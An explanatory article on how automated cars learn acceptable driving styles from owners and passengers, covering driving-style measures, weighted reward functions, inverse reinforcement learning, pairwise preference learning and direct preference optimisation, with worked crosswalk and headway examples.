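# Learning acceptable automated driving behaviour from occupants and other road users

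## What a driving style is and how a car learns one

Automated cars choose how to drive as well as where to go, and in most situations more than one way of driving is safe. For example, a car may be travelling at 30 km/h, 40 metres from a crosswalk, when someone at the kerb looks about to step out. The car can start braking at once, at a gentle 0.9 m/s², and stop at the line. It can also hold its speed for another 20 metres, then brake about twice as hard, at 1.7 m/s², and stop in the same place. A car can brake at about 7 m/s² on a dry road, so both plans leave plenty of braking capacity in reserve.

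A rule against collisions permits both plans, but they affect the people involved differently. If the car brakes early, its occupants (anyone riding in it, including a person in the driver's seat who is not driving) hardly feel the stop. But the car slows to about 22 km/h within 2.4 seconds, and if the person at the kerb was only waiting for a friend, it slowed unnecessarily. If the car brakes late, the occupants lose no time during those 2.4 seconds, but the pedestrian sees no sign that the car will stop.

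Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to make such choices on real streets. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes its cars in San Francisco starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has almost cleared the road. A Waymo manager told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic. One frequent rider who used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown now takes them there. A pedestrian was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it, and he preferred the old driving style.

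Even a stop that the operator considers safe can frighten people. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Waymo stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) from a two-year-old who had fallen in a crosswalk. Her father believed that she could easily have been killed. Waymo said that the car had detected the pedestrians and had already stopped before he pushed a stroller in front of it. A few anecdotes can't show how common either reaction is, but they show that requiring a car to be safe leaves much undecided about how it should drive.

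### Driving style and its measures

The term "driving style" comes from research on human drivers. Sagberg, Selpi and colleagues (2015), in *A review of research on driving styles and road safety*, compared nine earlier definitions and defined it as a "habitual way of driving" that is characteristic of a driver or a group. Their definition includes automatic habits as well as deliberate choices, but excludes behaviour that conditions alone determine, such as slowing down in fog when everybody does so. The idea also applies to software, which behaves consistently even though it has no habits in the psychological sense. An automated car's driving style is the consistent way it sets speed, distance, acceleration, braking and lane position when several safe choices exist.

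Speed is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often compare it with the speed limit or with other drivers' speeds on the same road. Time headway measures how closely a car follows another. It is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following car's speed. A car travelling 25 metres behind another at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has a time headway of 25 ÷ 13.9, or 1.8 seconds. At 100 km/h, the same distance gives a headway of only 0.9 seconds. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a short headway is not necessarily an emergency. The gap stays the same when both cars travel at equal speeds, and people can reasonably differ about how small a gap they like.

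Deceleration is how fast the car loses speed, and jerk is how fast its acceleration or deceleration changes. Two stops with the same peak deceleration can feel quite different if the braking builds over two seconds in one and almost at once in the other. Lateral position is where the car sits in its lane, which determines how much room it leaves a cyclist or a parked van.

### The defensive to aggressive scale

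Most studies place driving styles on a scale from defensive to aggressive. A more aggressive car drives faster, follows more closely, and accelerates and brakes harder. Engineers often express a style as a single number. *TGLD* (2025), a lane-changing system, represents aggressive, normal and defensive human drivers as 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In *STAGE* (2026) the user sets a "style value", and higher values make the car drive faster and overtake.

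Describing driving style with one number loses a lot of information. Itkonen, Lehtonen and Selpi (2020), in *Characterisation of motorway driving style using naturalistic driving data*, analysed recordings of 76 people driving instrumented Volvos on Swedish motorways, about nine hours each on average, with the assistance features off. They computed ten measures per driver and found that two underlying factors explained 67% of the variation. One, which they call intensity, covers hard acceleration, jerk and close following. The other, expediency, covers preferred speed and lane changing. Close following had some connection with both, but the factors were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.23, not statistically significant), so some people drive fast but smoothly and others slowly but jerkily.

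Those were human drivers on motorways without pedestrians, and city driving may not produce exactly two factors. The warning still applies in a city, though. A car that brakes sharply whenever someone stands near the kerb is defensive in the distance it keeps but aggressive in its jerk. A study that reports "people preferred the defensive style" may have varied speed, gaps and smoothness together, in which case readers can't tell which of them people liked.

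The scale can also rest on an assumption about people. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark for automated driving, allows an aggressive car more acceleration and jerk before marking it as uncomfortable, on the reasoning that an aggressive driver may find acceptable what a conservative one finds abrupt. That is plausible when the person is driving, but whether it holds when the same person is a passenger is an empirical question.

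### Who is driving, and who is only riding

The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, based on the roles of the person and the system (*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises it continuously. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may look away but has to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures inside its operating area, so the people in a robotaxi are just passengers. The level depends on the feature in use, so one car can offer several levels.

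The late stop at the crosswalk affects occupants differently depending on their role. While the car holds its speed, a supervising driver can see the pedestrian and has to decide whether to brake. Someone reading in a Level 3 car may feel the braking before noticing the pedestrian, and may wonder whether the car is about to hand back control. A robotaxi passenger has no decision to make but gets little warning of the braking.

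*Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving* (Peng, Horn and colleagues, 2024) describes such passengers as "out of the loop", meaning that they know less about the traffic around them, so unexpected braking can alarm them, interrupt their work or make them feel sick. The very slow pace of current prototypes may also cause discomfort, according to *Exploring user comfort in automated driving* (Peng, Öztürk and Nordhoff, 2023).

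People who still have working pedals can use them to show what they think of a car's driving style. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulator study in which participants tended to press the accelerator when the car drove defensively and the brake when it drove aggressively. Robotaxi passengers can't respond this way, so findings from one level of automation may not apply to another.

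### Comfort, trust, acceptance and preference

Comfort is the most common criterion for judging an automated driving style, but researchers don't agree on how to define it. Some define it as the absence of uneasiness and distress. Others also require a pleasant feeling, and still others include confidence that the car is operating safely. The engineering standard that Abouelazm and colleagues found is narrower still and concerns vibration reaching the spine. Under that standard, a smooth ride would rate well even if the car passed a cyclist so closely that the passenger flinched.

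Peng, Horn and colleagues studied what makes a ride comfortable or uncomfortable in a two-hour online workshop in July 2021. Nine specialists in automated vehicles wrote down words for both kinds of ride, first in taxis, buses and trains and then in automated cars. Some of the researchers later grouped the words. For automated cars, they identified seven aspects of comfort, including ease, perceived safety and being able to do something else during the ride, and ten aspects of discomfort, including lack of control, lack of privacy and lack of trust in AI. The team concluded that removing discomfort does not by itself make a ride comfortable.

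Heart rate and skin conductance can pick up the agitation that tends to come with discomfort, but they are likely to miss comfort, which is calmer. A study that records physiological stress may therefore be measuring something different from one that asks "how comfortable was that?"

The specialists also disagreed about whether passengers would want their car to drive as a "good citizen" that never speeds and stays in its lane. One said they would be unhappy in a car that was too cautious. Another rarely used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and gap, because it stuck to the limit while everyone nearby went faster. On this account, comfort depends partly on how the car looks to people outside it. All nine specialists co-authored the paper and none took part as an ordinary passenger, so the workshop is better evidence of how experts use the word "comfort" than of what riders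 feel. The question remains open, and Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring passengers’ comfort and perceived safety in automated driving*, put definitions back on the agenda of another workshop.

Researchers define trust more consistently. Most follow John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A passenger can trust a car without feeling comfortable in it, for example when they are quite sure that it will stop for a pedestrian but dislike how it stops.

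Surveys usually treat acceptance as an intention to use automated vehicles, as Pan and colleagues did with 202 respondents. For driving style, a narrower definition is more useful. People accept a style if they find it good enough to ride with, or to share the road with, even if they would like another better. They prefer a style if they rank it above the alternatives on offer. Someone can prefer early braking to late braking and accept both or neither. If researchers ask participants only which of two drives was better, they won't learn whether either was acceptable.

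### The reward function

To act on any of this, a car needs the wishes in a form it can compute. The usual form is a reward function, a formula that scores possible driving behaviour so that the car can choose, or learn, whatever scores highest. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed the reward functions that researchers use to train driving software by trial and error, and sorted their contents into four groups. Put together as a weighted sum, they look like this:

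reward = (w₁ × safety) + (w₂ × progress) + (w₃ × comfort) + (w₄ × traffic rules)

Each term is a score that the car computes from measurements such as speed, headway or jerk. Each w is a weight that sets how much its term counts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms that this weighted sum is the typical design. It is appealing partly because a sum is easy to compute and read, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) notes.

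The weights determine which plan the car picks at the crosswalk. Suppose the car counts one penalty point for every second it takes to reach the line and two for every m/s² of braking, and picks the plan with the fewest points. Early braking takes 9.6 seconds and scores 9.6 + 2 × 0.9 = 11.4. Late braking takes 7.2 seconds and scores 7.2 + 2 × 1.7 = 10.6, so the car brakes late. If the weight on braking rises from two to four, early braking scores 13.2 and late braking 14.0, so the car brakes early.

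If the weight is two again and each second in which the pedestrian sees no sign of slowing adds one point, late braking totals 13.0 points and early braking 11.4. The car again brakes early, this time for the pedestrian's sake. Neither plan leads to a collision in any version of the example.

A weighted sum can give a dangerous action the best score. Abouelazm and colleagues relay an example in which a parked obstacle blocks the car's path. If the penalty for waiting keeps growing, it can eventually exceed the penalty for a crash, and driving into the obstacle then scores best. They also found that several published reward functions omit comfort entirely, and that a weight that suits one manoeuvre or setting may not suit another. *Drive My Way* (2026) addresses this last problem by adjusting the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort to the traffic situation and the style the user asks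 for. The reward functions that Abouelazm and colleagues describe treat pedestrians mainly as people to avoid hitting or to yield to, and where they include comfort, it is the passenger's.

Engineers can set the weights by hand, but they have little to guide them. They can instead learn the weights from people's demonstrations or judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of how someone drives. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) did this with recordings of ten pairs of drivers. Preference learning infers a reward function from people's judgements of which of two or more drives was best. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tried this on three simulated passengers.

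### Four views of whose wishes count

Neither method determines whose demonstrations or judgements the car should learn from. One view is that it should copy its owner's driving habits. A second is that it should learn how its occupants like to be driven, which may differ from how any of them drives. A third is that the reward function should also include the interests of other road users, with their own weights. A fourth is that public rules should come first, and that anyone's preferences should apply only within those rules.

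The views differ on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. One is whether people want to be driven the way they drive or the way they believe they drive. Another is how far a car can depart from their favourite style before they stop accepting it. A third is how a car's driving style affects a pedestrian at the kerb, and whether occupants and pedestrians want different things there. If they do, somebody has to decide how much weight each group gets, and data on preferences alone cannot settle that.

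## The view that the car should drive like its owner

In July 2026 a Tesla user complained on X that the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, kept leaving the carpool lane to join slower traffic. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that cars would start to remember each person's interventions and adjust to their preferences, according to *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Until then the software had driven much the same way for everyone.

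Many researchers start from the idea that people want an automated car to drive as they do. *STAGE* is based on the expectation that people who choose automated driving will want it to closely resemble their own habits. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, call this the natural answer, although they later dispute it. They point to the expression "back seat driving", which suggests that people want whoever is driving to do what they would have done themselves.

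### Why familiar driving might be better

One reason to copy the owner is that familiar driving is easy to predict. Pan and colleagues describe driving style as a source of cues that occupants use to form expectations about what the car will do next. If a car usually starts braking for a red light where its owner would, the braking doesn't surprise her, and if it hasn't braked by that point, she has an early sign that it may have missed the light. This matters most at Level 2, where she has to supervise the car. But people can also get used to a style that isn't theirs, so predictability is at least as much a reason to make the car consistent as to make it drive like its owner.

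A second reason comes from a theory of what drivers try to achieve. Summala (2005), in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts*, proposed a "multiple comfort model", in which drivers keep several things within a comfortable range at once. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, set out four of them:

- Drivers keep margins of space and time to other vehicles, obstacles and the road edge.
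- They keep the ride smooth. For example, they tend to drive through a yellow light if stopping would take more than about 3 to 3.5 m/s² of braking.
- They follow formal rules, and also informal ones such as keeping up with the traffic.
- They want the trip to progress as expected, so having to slow down can feel like a punishment.

These ranges differ between people. A car that copies its owner should stay within all of the owner's ranges, because the owner's driving already does. A car with someone else's style might follow too closely or drive too slowly for the owner.

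The theory gives a reason to think that people will accept their own driving style, though not that they will prefer it. Summala calls it a "satisficing" model, meaning that drivers look for something good enough rather than the best. Both stops at the crosswalk, at 0.9 and 1.7 m/s², are much gentler than the braking that drivers avoid at yellow lights, so a driver could be comfortable with either. The model doesn't predict which she would like better.

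The third reason concerns the moment when the car hands back control. The psychologist Ray Fuller's task-capability model, from 2000, treats the difficulty of driving as the relation between the demands of the road and the driver's capability at that moment. Traffic, weather and speed add to the demand. Skill raises capability and tiredness lowers it. As demand approaches capability, driving feels harder and riskier, and if demand exceeds it, the driver may lose control.

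Summala notes that drivers set much of the demand of the driving task themselves, mainly by choosing their speed. The 103 people surveyed by Delmas and colleagues said they would drive at about 128 km/h on a highway in clear weather and 107 km/h in heavy rain. If a car held 128 km/h in the rain and its owner then had to take over, she would face a harder task than she would have chosen. She could normally handle the task if the car had already slowed down as she does.

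The argument is weak where it relies on the word "normally", because someone who has been reading for ten minutes is out of the loop and less capable than usual just when she has to take over. Fuller's model then implies that, before a handover, the car should drive more cautiously than its owner would. The argument also doesn't apply to a robotaxi, which never hands over control to its passengers.

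### Learning a style from recorded drives

For a car to drive like its owner, someone has to turn the owner's habits into a reward function. Experts can tune the settings by hand, but *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* describes this as tedious, with results that tend not to carry over to new situations. A person can more easily show what she wants by driving.

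Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), in *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration*, brought this approach to individual driving styles, using inverse reinforcement learning. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The owner drives, and the car records its own movements and those of nearby vehicles.
2. The software reduces each drive to a few numbers, called features, such as average headway, acceleration and jerk.
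3. The software guesses a set of weights, works out how a car with those weights would drive in the same situations, and computes the same features for that car.
4. If the simulated car follows more closely than the owner did, the software raises the penalty for closeness. It does the same for the other features and repeats the process until the two sets of features agree.

This is called feature matching, and on its own it leaves the weights ambiguous. If every weight is zero, for example, all drives score the same, so the owner's drives tie for best. People are also inconsistent, so no single set of weights makes all their drives optimal.

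Brian Ziebart and colleagues offered a solution in 2008, which they used to model the routes that taxi drivers chose. Their maximum-entropy method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose drives with a high reward:

P(drive) = exp(w · f(drive)) ÷ Z

Here f(drive) is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and the reward, w · f(drive), is the weighted sum of the features. Z is the sum of exp(w · f(drive)) over all possible drives, so that the probabilities add up to one. A drive whose reward is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

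The software then looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. It can tell which way to move each weight from a simple difference:

average feature in the owner's drives − average feature that the model expects

The search ends when this difference reaches zero for every feature, so the most probable weights are also the ones that match the features. Many probability distributions would match them, but this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible about the driver beyond the match. Finding the expected features over every possible drive takes a lot of computation, so practical systems often use a sample of drives or only the highest-scoring one.

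### Two drivers and their weights

Suppose that one driver keeps a headway of one second and another keeps two. The car counts one penalty point per second of headway, because a long gap invites other cars to cut in. It also counts a penalty for closeness, which is a weight c divided by the headway h:

penalty = h + c ÷ h

The reward is the same number with a minus sign, so the car picks the headway with the smallest penalty.

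| Headway | Penalty if c = 1 | Penalty if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 seconds | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 seconds | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The software starts with c = 1 for both drivers. The simulated car then keeps a one-second headway, which matches the first driver but is too short for the second, so the software raises c for the second driver. At c = 2 the best headway is about 1.4 seconds, and at c = 4 it is two seconds, which matches the second driver, so the search can stop. With this formula, someone who keeps twice the headway therefore gets four times the weight on closeness.

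The maximum-entropy form also represents how consistent a driver is. With c = 4, a two-second headway scores one point better than a one-second headway, so the model treats it as 2.7 times as likely. If the second driver hardly ever drops to one second, the software can double both weights. The best headway is still two seconds, but it now scores two points better than one second and is 7.4 times as likely.

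The calculation doesn't show why a driver kept a given gap. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke found that drivers consistently accepted shorter time gaps when they were in a hurry. They distinguish a comfort boundary, which drivers don't cross without some extra motive, from a "dread" boundary, which they don't willingly cross even then. If the second driver was late for work in all her recorded drives, the software might give her a weight of 1, and her car would tailgate even when she wasn't in a hurry.

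### What has replaced the 2015 method

Kuderer and colleagues relied on features that people chose in advance. Newer systems use neural networks to learn a compact description of each driver. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) represent a driver as three numbers learned from recordings in a simulator. They can then shift those numbers to make the car more cautious or more aggressive than its owner while trying to keep the rest of her style. *PersonaDrive* (2026) instead retrieves examples of human driving in the desired style while the car is running, so changing the style requires no retraining.

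In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. They recorded 50 people driving four one-kilometre routes in a simulator, several of them many times, for a total of 55 hours. A second network learned to describe any drive with ten style measures. They then retrained only the last part of the driving network, which outputs the path, so that its paths matched one person's style measures.

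In the study's comparison of methods, inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.659 for style similarity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Directly imitating the driver's actions scored 0.681, and the study's own method scored 0.706. Participants could also compare the retrained car with the original, and they preferred the retrained car 76% of the time on one route and 72% on the other.

Those figures overstate how well the personalisation worked. In the main experiment, retraining raised the average similarity between the car and its driver only from 0.665 to 0.680. On the same scale, repeated drives by one person scored 0.941 and drives by two different people scored 0.681, so the personalised car resembled its driver about as much as a stranger did. Copying an individual's style is still largely an unsolved technical problem, whether or not it is the right goal.

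### From how people drive to how they want to be driven

All these methods infer how a person wants to be driven from how that person drives. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that most work on personalised driver assistance assumes this inference is valid, and that researchers usually check how well the car imitates the driver rather than whether the driver is happier with it.

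An owner may not want her car to drive as she does. A driver who keeps a one-second headway has her foot near the brake and knows what she is about to do. As a passenger she has neither advantage, so the same gap may bother her more. The weight of 1 describes a trade-off she made while in control. Experiments that compare people's own driving style with the style they prefer in an automated car have produced conflicting results.

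People who favour copying the owner's style can accept some departure from it. Schrum and colleagues treat that style as a starting point and let the car drive somewhat more cautiously or aggressively. This is a sensible compromise, but the car needs another source of information to set the size of the adjustment, because the owner's demonstrations can't determine it.

### Bad habits

Even if people did want to be driven as they drive, their driving includes mistakes and offences. The maximum-entropy method copes fairly well with occasional mistakes, because it treats them as unlikely choices and they have little effect on the averages. It has no such protection against regular mistakes, so if somebody rolls through the same stop sign every morning, it will estimate that she places little weight on stopping. Haberler's *Tesla'nın Yeni Güncellemesi* (2026) reports that safety experts have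 this worry about Tesla's plans.

The usual reply is to filter the demonstrations. Basu and colleagues describe this as borrowing the user's style "though not the imperfections". Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, built a system that partly does this. It learns from the driver's corrections, made by pressing a pedal or changing the set speed while the car is controlling its own speed. It assumes people press the pedal late, so it applies the correction up to three seconds earlier. It also assumes they overreact, so it moves only halfway from its old speed to theirs.

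Forty-three people who regularly used driver assistance tried the system in a simulator. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time people spent overriding the system fell from 55% to 23%. Everyone tried the ordinary version first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The system also learned from accidental inputs, which people found irritating to undo, and it could drive faster than the speed on its display. The team recommends that the system learn only from corrections a driver makes repeatedly in the same place.

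That would remove slips, but not bad habits such as speeding down the same street every day, because habits are consistent. To remove those, engineers need a standard of good driving that doesn't come from the owner's behaviour. Schrum and colleagues build one into the car by having a conventional controller keep the network's proposed following distance within safety limits. Such limits can also erase the differences between drivers that the car was supposed to learn. With a minimum headway of two seconds, both drivers in the example would get the same gap.

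### People who don't drive

Somebody who is blind, or who never learned to drive, has no driving style for the car to copy. An owner who lets the car do most of her driving stops producing new demonstrations, and her old ones may no longer suit her.

*Drive My Way* suggests one way round this. Thirty drivers answered questions about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, and were recorded driving in twenty simulated situations. A network was then trained to match each person's written profile to their driving. In principle, a newcomer could fill in the questionnaire and receive a style without driving. But the car would copy the driving of people with similar answers, and a non-driver would have to leave the driving history blank.

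The car could also learn from a passenger's corrections, which she could make without pedals, for instance by telling it to slow down. These would show the car how she likes to be driven, so it would no longer matter how she drives or whether she has ever driven.

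## The view that the car should learn how its occupants want to be driven

The car could ask a passenger to judge whole rides and work out from her answers how she likes to be driven. If it instead waits for her to tell it to slow down, she has already felt what she disliked. The main argument for learning from her judgments is that the car drives for its occupants, so their opinion of the ride matters more than how they would drive.

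People can also recognise a good ride without being able to produce one. Someone who has never driven can tell that one stop was smoother than another. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out that people find some driving, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, hard to demonstrate or score. They instead show people two drives and ask which is better. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) contrasts this with asking someone to rate a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10. A passenger who gives her first ride a 7 may wish she had given it a 5 after trying a better one, but she can still say which she preferred.

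### From two rides to a set of weights

Suppose that a passenger has compared two rides, A and B. Preference learning assumes that each ride has a reward for her, and that she usually, but not always, picks the ride with the higher reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which underlies many methods that learn from pairs, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026). It is also what the maximum-entropy formula becomes when there are only two possible drives. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If ride A has a reward of 1.0 and ride B a reward of 0.2, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

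The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of −99.0 and −99.8 also give 0.69. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether she would accept either ride.

The scores of the two stops at the crosswalk also differ by 0.8. With the original weights (one penalty point per second and two per m/s² of braking), the late stop scores better, so the car predicts a 0.69 probability that a passenger will prefer it.

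Now suppose that she prefers the early stop. The car had given that answer a probability of only 0.31, so it should raise the weight on gentle braking. A common way to do this is:

new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − probability of her answer) × advantage of the chosen ride

The early stop brakes 0.8 m/s² less hard than the late stop. If the step size is one and the weight on time stays fixed, the weight on braking rises to 2 + 0.69 × 0.8 = 2.55. The car now gives her answer a probability of 0.41. If she had chosen the late stop, which the car had rated more likely, the weight would have fallen only to 1.75, because more probable answers change the weights less.

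A single number for each weight doesn't show how certain the estimate is. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) instead keep a probability for every possible set of weights. After each answer, the software multiplies each probability by how likely that answer was under those weights, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the weight on braking is initially equally likely to be two or four. At four, the early stop is better by 0.8. One answer in favour of the early stop raises the probability of four from 50% to 69%, and a second raises it to 83%.

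### Choosing which rides to compare

An occupant's choice between two drives provides at most one bit of information, and usually much less, so it matters which drives the car asks about. Sadigh and her co-authors introduced an active method in which the software composes both drives itself. It looks for the pair for which the occupant's answer should rule out as many of the remaining sets of weights as possible, an approach they call volume removal. In a simulated driving task, this method found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't compose new drives.

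Bıyık and colleagues later found a flaw in volume removal. The method favours questions whose answers the car can't predict, and the car can't predict which of two identical rides a passenger will choose. Such a pair therefore gets the best possible score, although the car learns nothing from the answer. The researchers' example is a household robot that asks whether its owner would prefer it to move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

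Their remedy was to choose questions by information gain:

information gain = the car's uncertainty about the answer − the passenger's own uncertainty

The best question is then one the passenger can answer easily but the car can't answer for her. The table shows this for the car that is unsure whether the weight on braking is two or four, with uncertainty measured in bits.

| Comparison | Car's uncertainty | Passenger's uncertainty | Information gain |
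|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical stops | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One early stop or one late stop | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| A ride with two early stops or a ride with two late stops | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Volume removal rates all three comparisons as equally good. Information gain picks the last, where the rides differ most. It led to faster learning in simulations, and people who tried it with a real robot found its questions easier to answer. Bıyık and colleagues also worked out that the system should stop asking when the expected information is no longer worth the person's time.

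Finding the best question also takes computing time, so the method in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) generates several at once. More basically, the car may be learning more than it needs. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that choosing questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights can work poorly. For example, if two sets of weights lead to the same driving, a question that distinguishes between them is wasted.

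Asking better questions doesn't help if the reward function leaves out what the passenger cares about. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane, but not jerk. If a passenger disliked jerky rides, the system would have inferred a dislike of whatever tended to accompany the jerks, such as high speed. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues used a neural network to learn an extra feature from people's answers. Adding this feature predicted their choices better than using the hand-picked features alone, and the results differed from person to person.

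### Learning from a passenger's emotions

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* applies the pairwise formula without asking passengers any questions. It assumes that a passenger prefers the ride with the higher average emotion score. In a real car, the score might come from sensors that monitor the occupants, but so far the researchers have only calculated it with formulas for three simulated passengers. Alice likes speed and cares about nothing else. Bob likes speed but dislikes hard acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey likes speed until she starts to feel sick, and then she hates the ride.

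The car picks the driving plan with the lowest total penalty:

penalty = 0.5 × (w₁ × slowness + w₂ × sickness + w₃ × acceleration) + 0.5 × collision risk

The three weights inside the brackets add up to one, and learning changes only these three. The weight on collision risk stays fixed, so a passenger's taste for speed can't reduce it. A separate safety supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and changes the command if it predicts that the car will collide or leave the road.

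The team tested each of the three passengers at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, making nine cases. In each case, the car learned from 256 simulated motorway rides of up to a minute each. When Alice was least prone to sickness, the weight on speed rose from 0.33 to 0.87 and her average speed rose from 17.3 to 18.8 m/s. Average emotion improved in seven of the nine cases. There were no collisions in almost 3,500 rides with the full system, and the supervisor intervened in 1.6% of the learning steps.

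The evidence for the seven improvements is limited because each average comes from only four test rides. In two of Alice's three cases, only one of the four rides improved. The two failures were one of Bob's cases and one of Zoey's, and Zoey's shows a weakness of weighted sums. In one test ride, the version of Zoey most prone to sickness felt ill for about eight seconds, and her average score over the four rides fell from 0.7 to −33. A weighted sum lets extra speed make up for some sickness, but nothing could make up for hers. She needed a firm limit on sickness, which the system didn't have.

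The learned weights are also hard to interpret. The system gave sickness a weight of 0.81 when Bob was least prone to it and 0.03 when he was most prone to it, although the formula for his emotions was the same. Hard acceleration causes both discomfort and sickness, so quite different weights can explain the same choices.

Even when the weight on collision risk is fixed, a strong wish for speed can outweigh the penalty for getting close to other cars, so the risk can still vary. Among the passengers most prone to sickness, Alice's car came within an average of 1.6 seconds of a collision at its closest point in each ride, compared with 3.8 seconds for Bob's. Four rides each are too few to establish the size of that difference, but they show why the system needs a supervisor as well as a fixed weight. The supervisor and the planner's fallback also need improvement, because they sometimes exceeded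 the car's normal limits on acceleration.

### Habits and instructions

*Drive My Way* combines preferences from two sources. The long-term preferences come from how thirty people drove in a simulator, so that part of the system belongs with the view that the car should copy its owner. Neither source uses passengers' judgements of rides.

The other source is instructions in ordinary language, such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". For each combination of instruction and traffic situation, GPT-5 proposed weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, along with a preferred speed and limits on closeness and acceleration, and experts reviewed the proposals. To train the driving network, the team had it produce four responses to each input, scored them with these reward functions and made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

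The instructions changed how the car drove. On Bench2Drive, a set of simulated test routes, the car averaged 7.7 m/s with aggressive instructions and 6.2 m/s with conservative ones. It successfully completed 67% of routes in the aggressive style and 72% in the conservative style. When the team kept the three weights fixed, the two speeds were almost the same (7.9 and 7.8 m/s), so most of the speed difference came from changing the weights.

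To test the long-term part, the team sorted drivers into groups by style and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right group. For four drivers, two of whom the system hadn't trained on, the car's driving fell into the right group on 83% to 92% of test routes, compared with 25% to 58% for a system that adjusted only the balance between speed and comfort. Ten evaluators compared the car's driving with recordings of the same drivers and rated the similarity at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 on average.

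These results show that the car can follow a style, but nobody was asked whether they would like to ride in it. A comparison by Dong and colleagues has the same problem. It measured similarity to the driver, and preference learning scored 0.680, almost the same as direct imitation. Similarity to the driver is a poor test of preference learning, which is useful mainly when people want something other than their own driving.

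The instructions are closer to what a passenger wants at the time, but they still need interpreting. A passenger who says "I'm tired" may want a gentler ride or a quicker trip home. In *Drive My Way*, the interpretation comes from GPT-5 and the experts. Five evaluators watched clips and rated how well the driving matched the intended style, giving the system between 7.2 and 9.3 out of 10. These ratings don't measure whether a tired passenger would have wanted that style.

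### Direct preference optimisation

The methods so far learn a reward function first and then find driving that scores well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, combines the two steps. A driving network of the right kind already gives each possible path a probability. DPO treats the change in that probability since the start of preference training as the path's reward:

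R(path) = β × log(new probability ÷ original probability)

Training puts these rewards into the pairwise formula and adjusts the network so that the formula gives the preferred path in each pair a higher probability of being chosen over the other. The setting β controls how much the network's driving has to change from the original to satisfy a given preference.

For example, a network might choose the late stop 60% of the time and the early stop 40% before training. Both rewards are then zero, so the formula gives each stop an even chance of winning. If the early stop is preferred and training reverses the two percentages, the early stop's reward becomes 0.41β and the late stop's −0.41β. With β at 1, the early stop's probability of winning rises to 0.69. With β at 0.1, it rises to only 0.52, so training would keep making early stops more likely.

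Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, used this method to make a driving network safer. No passenger judged any of the pairs. A simulator scored each possible path instead:

score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

For each scene, the team sampled 1,024 paths from the network. The preferred path was the one that best combined this score with similarity to the human driver's path. The rejected path was the one closest to the human's among those that scored below 0.3. This taught the network to avoid driving that looks human but is dangerous, such as a path that almost matches a driver's overtaking manoeuvre but drifts out of the lane.

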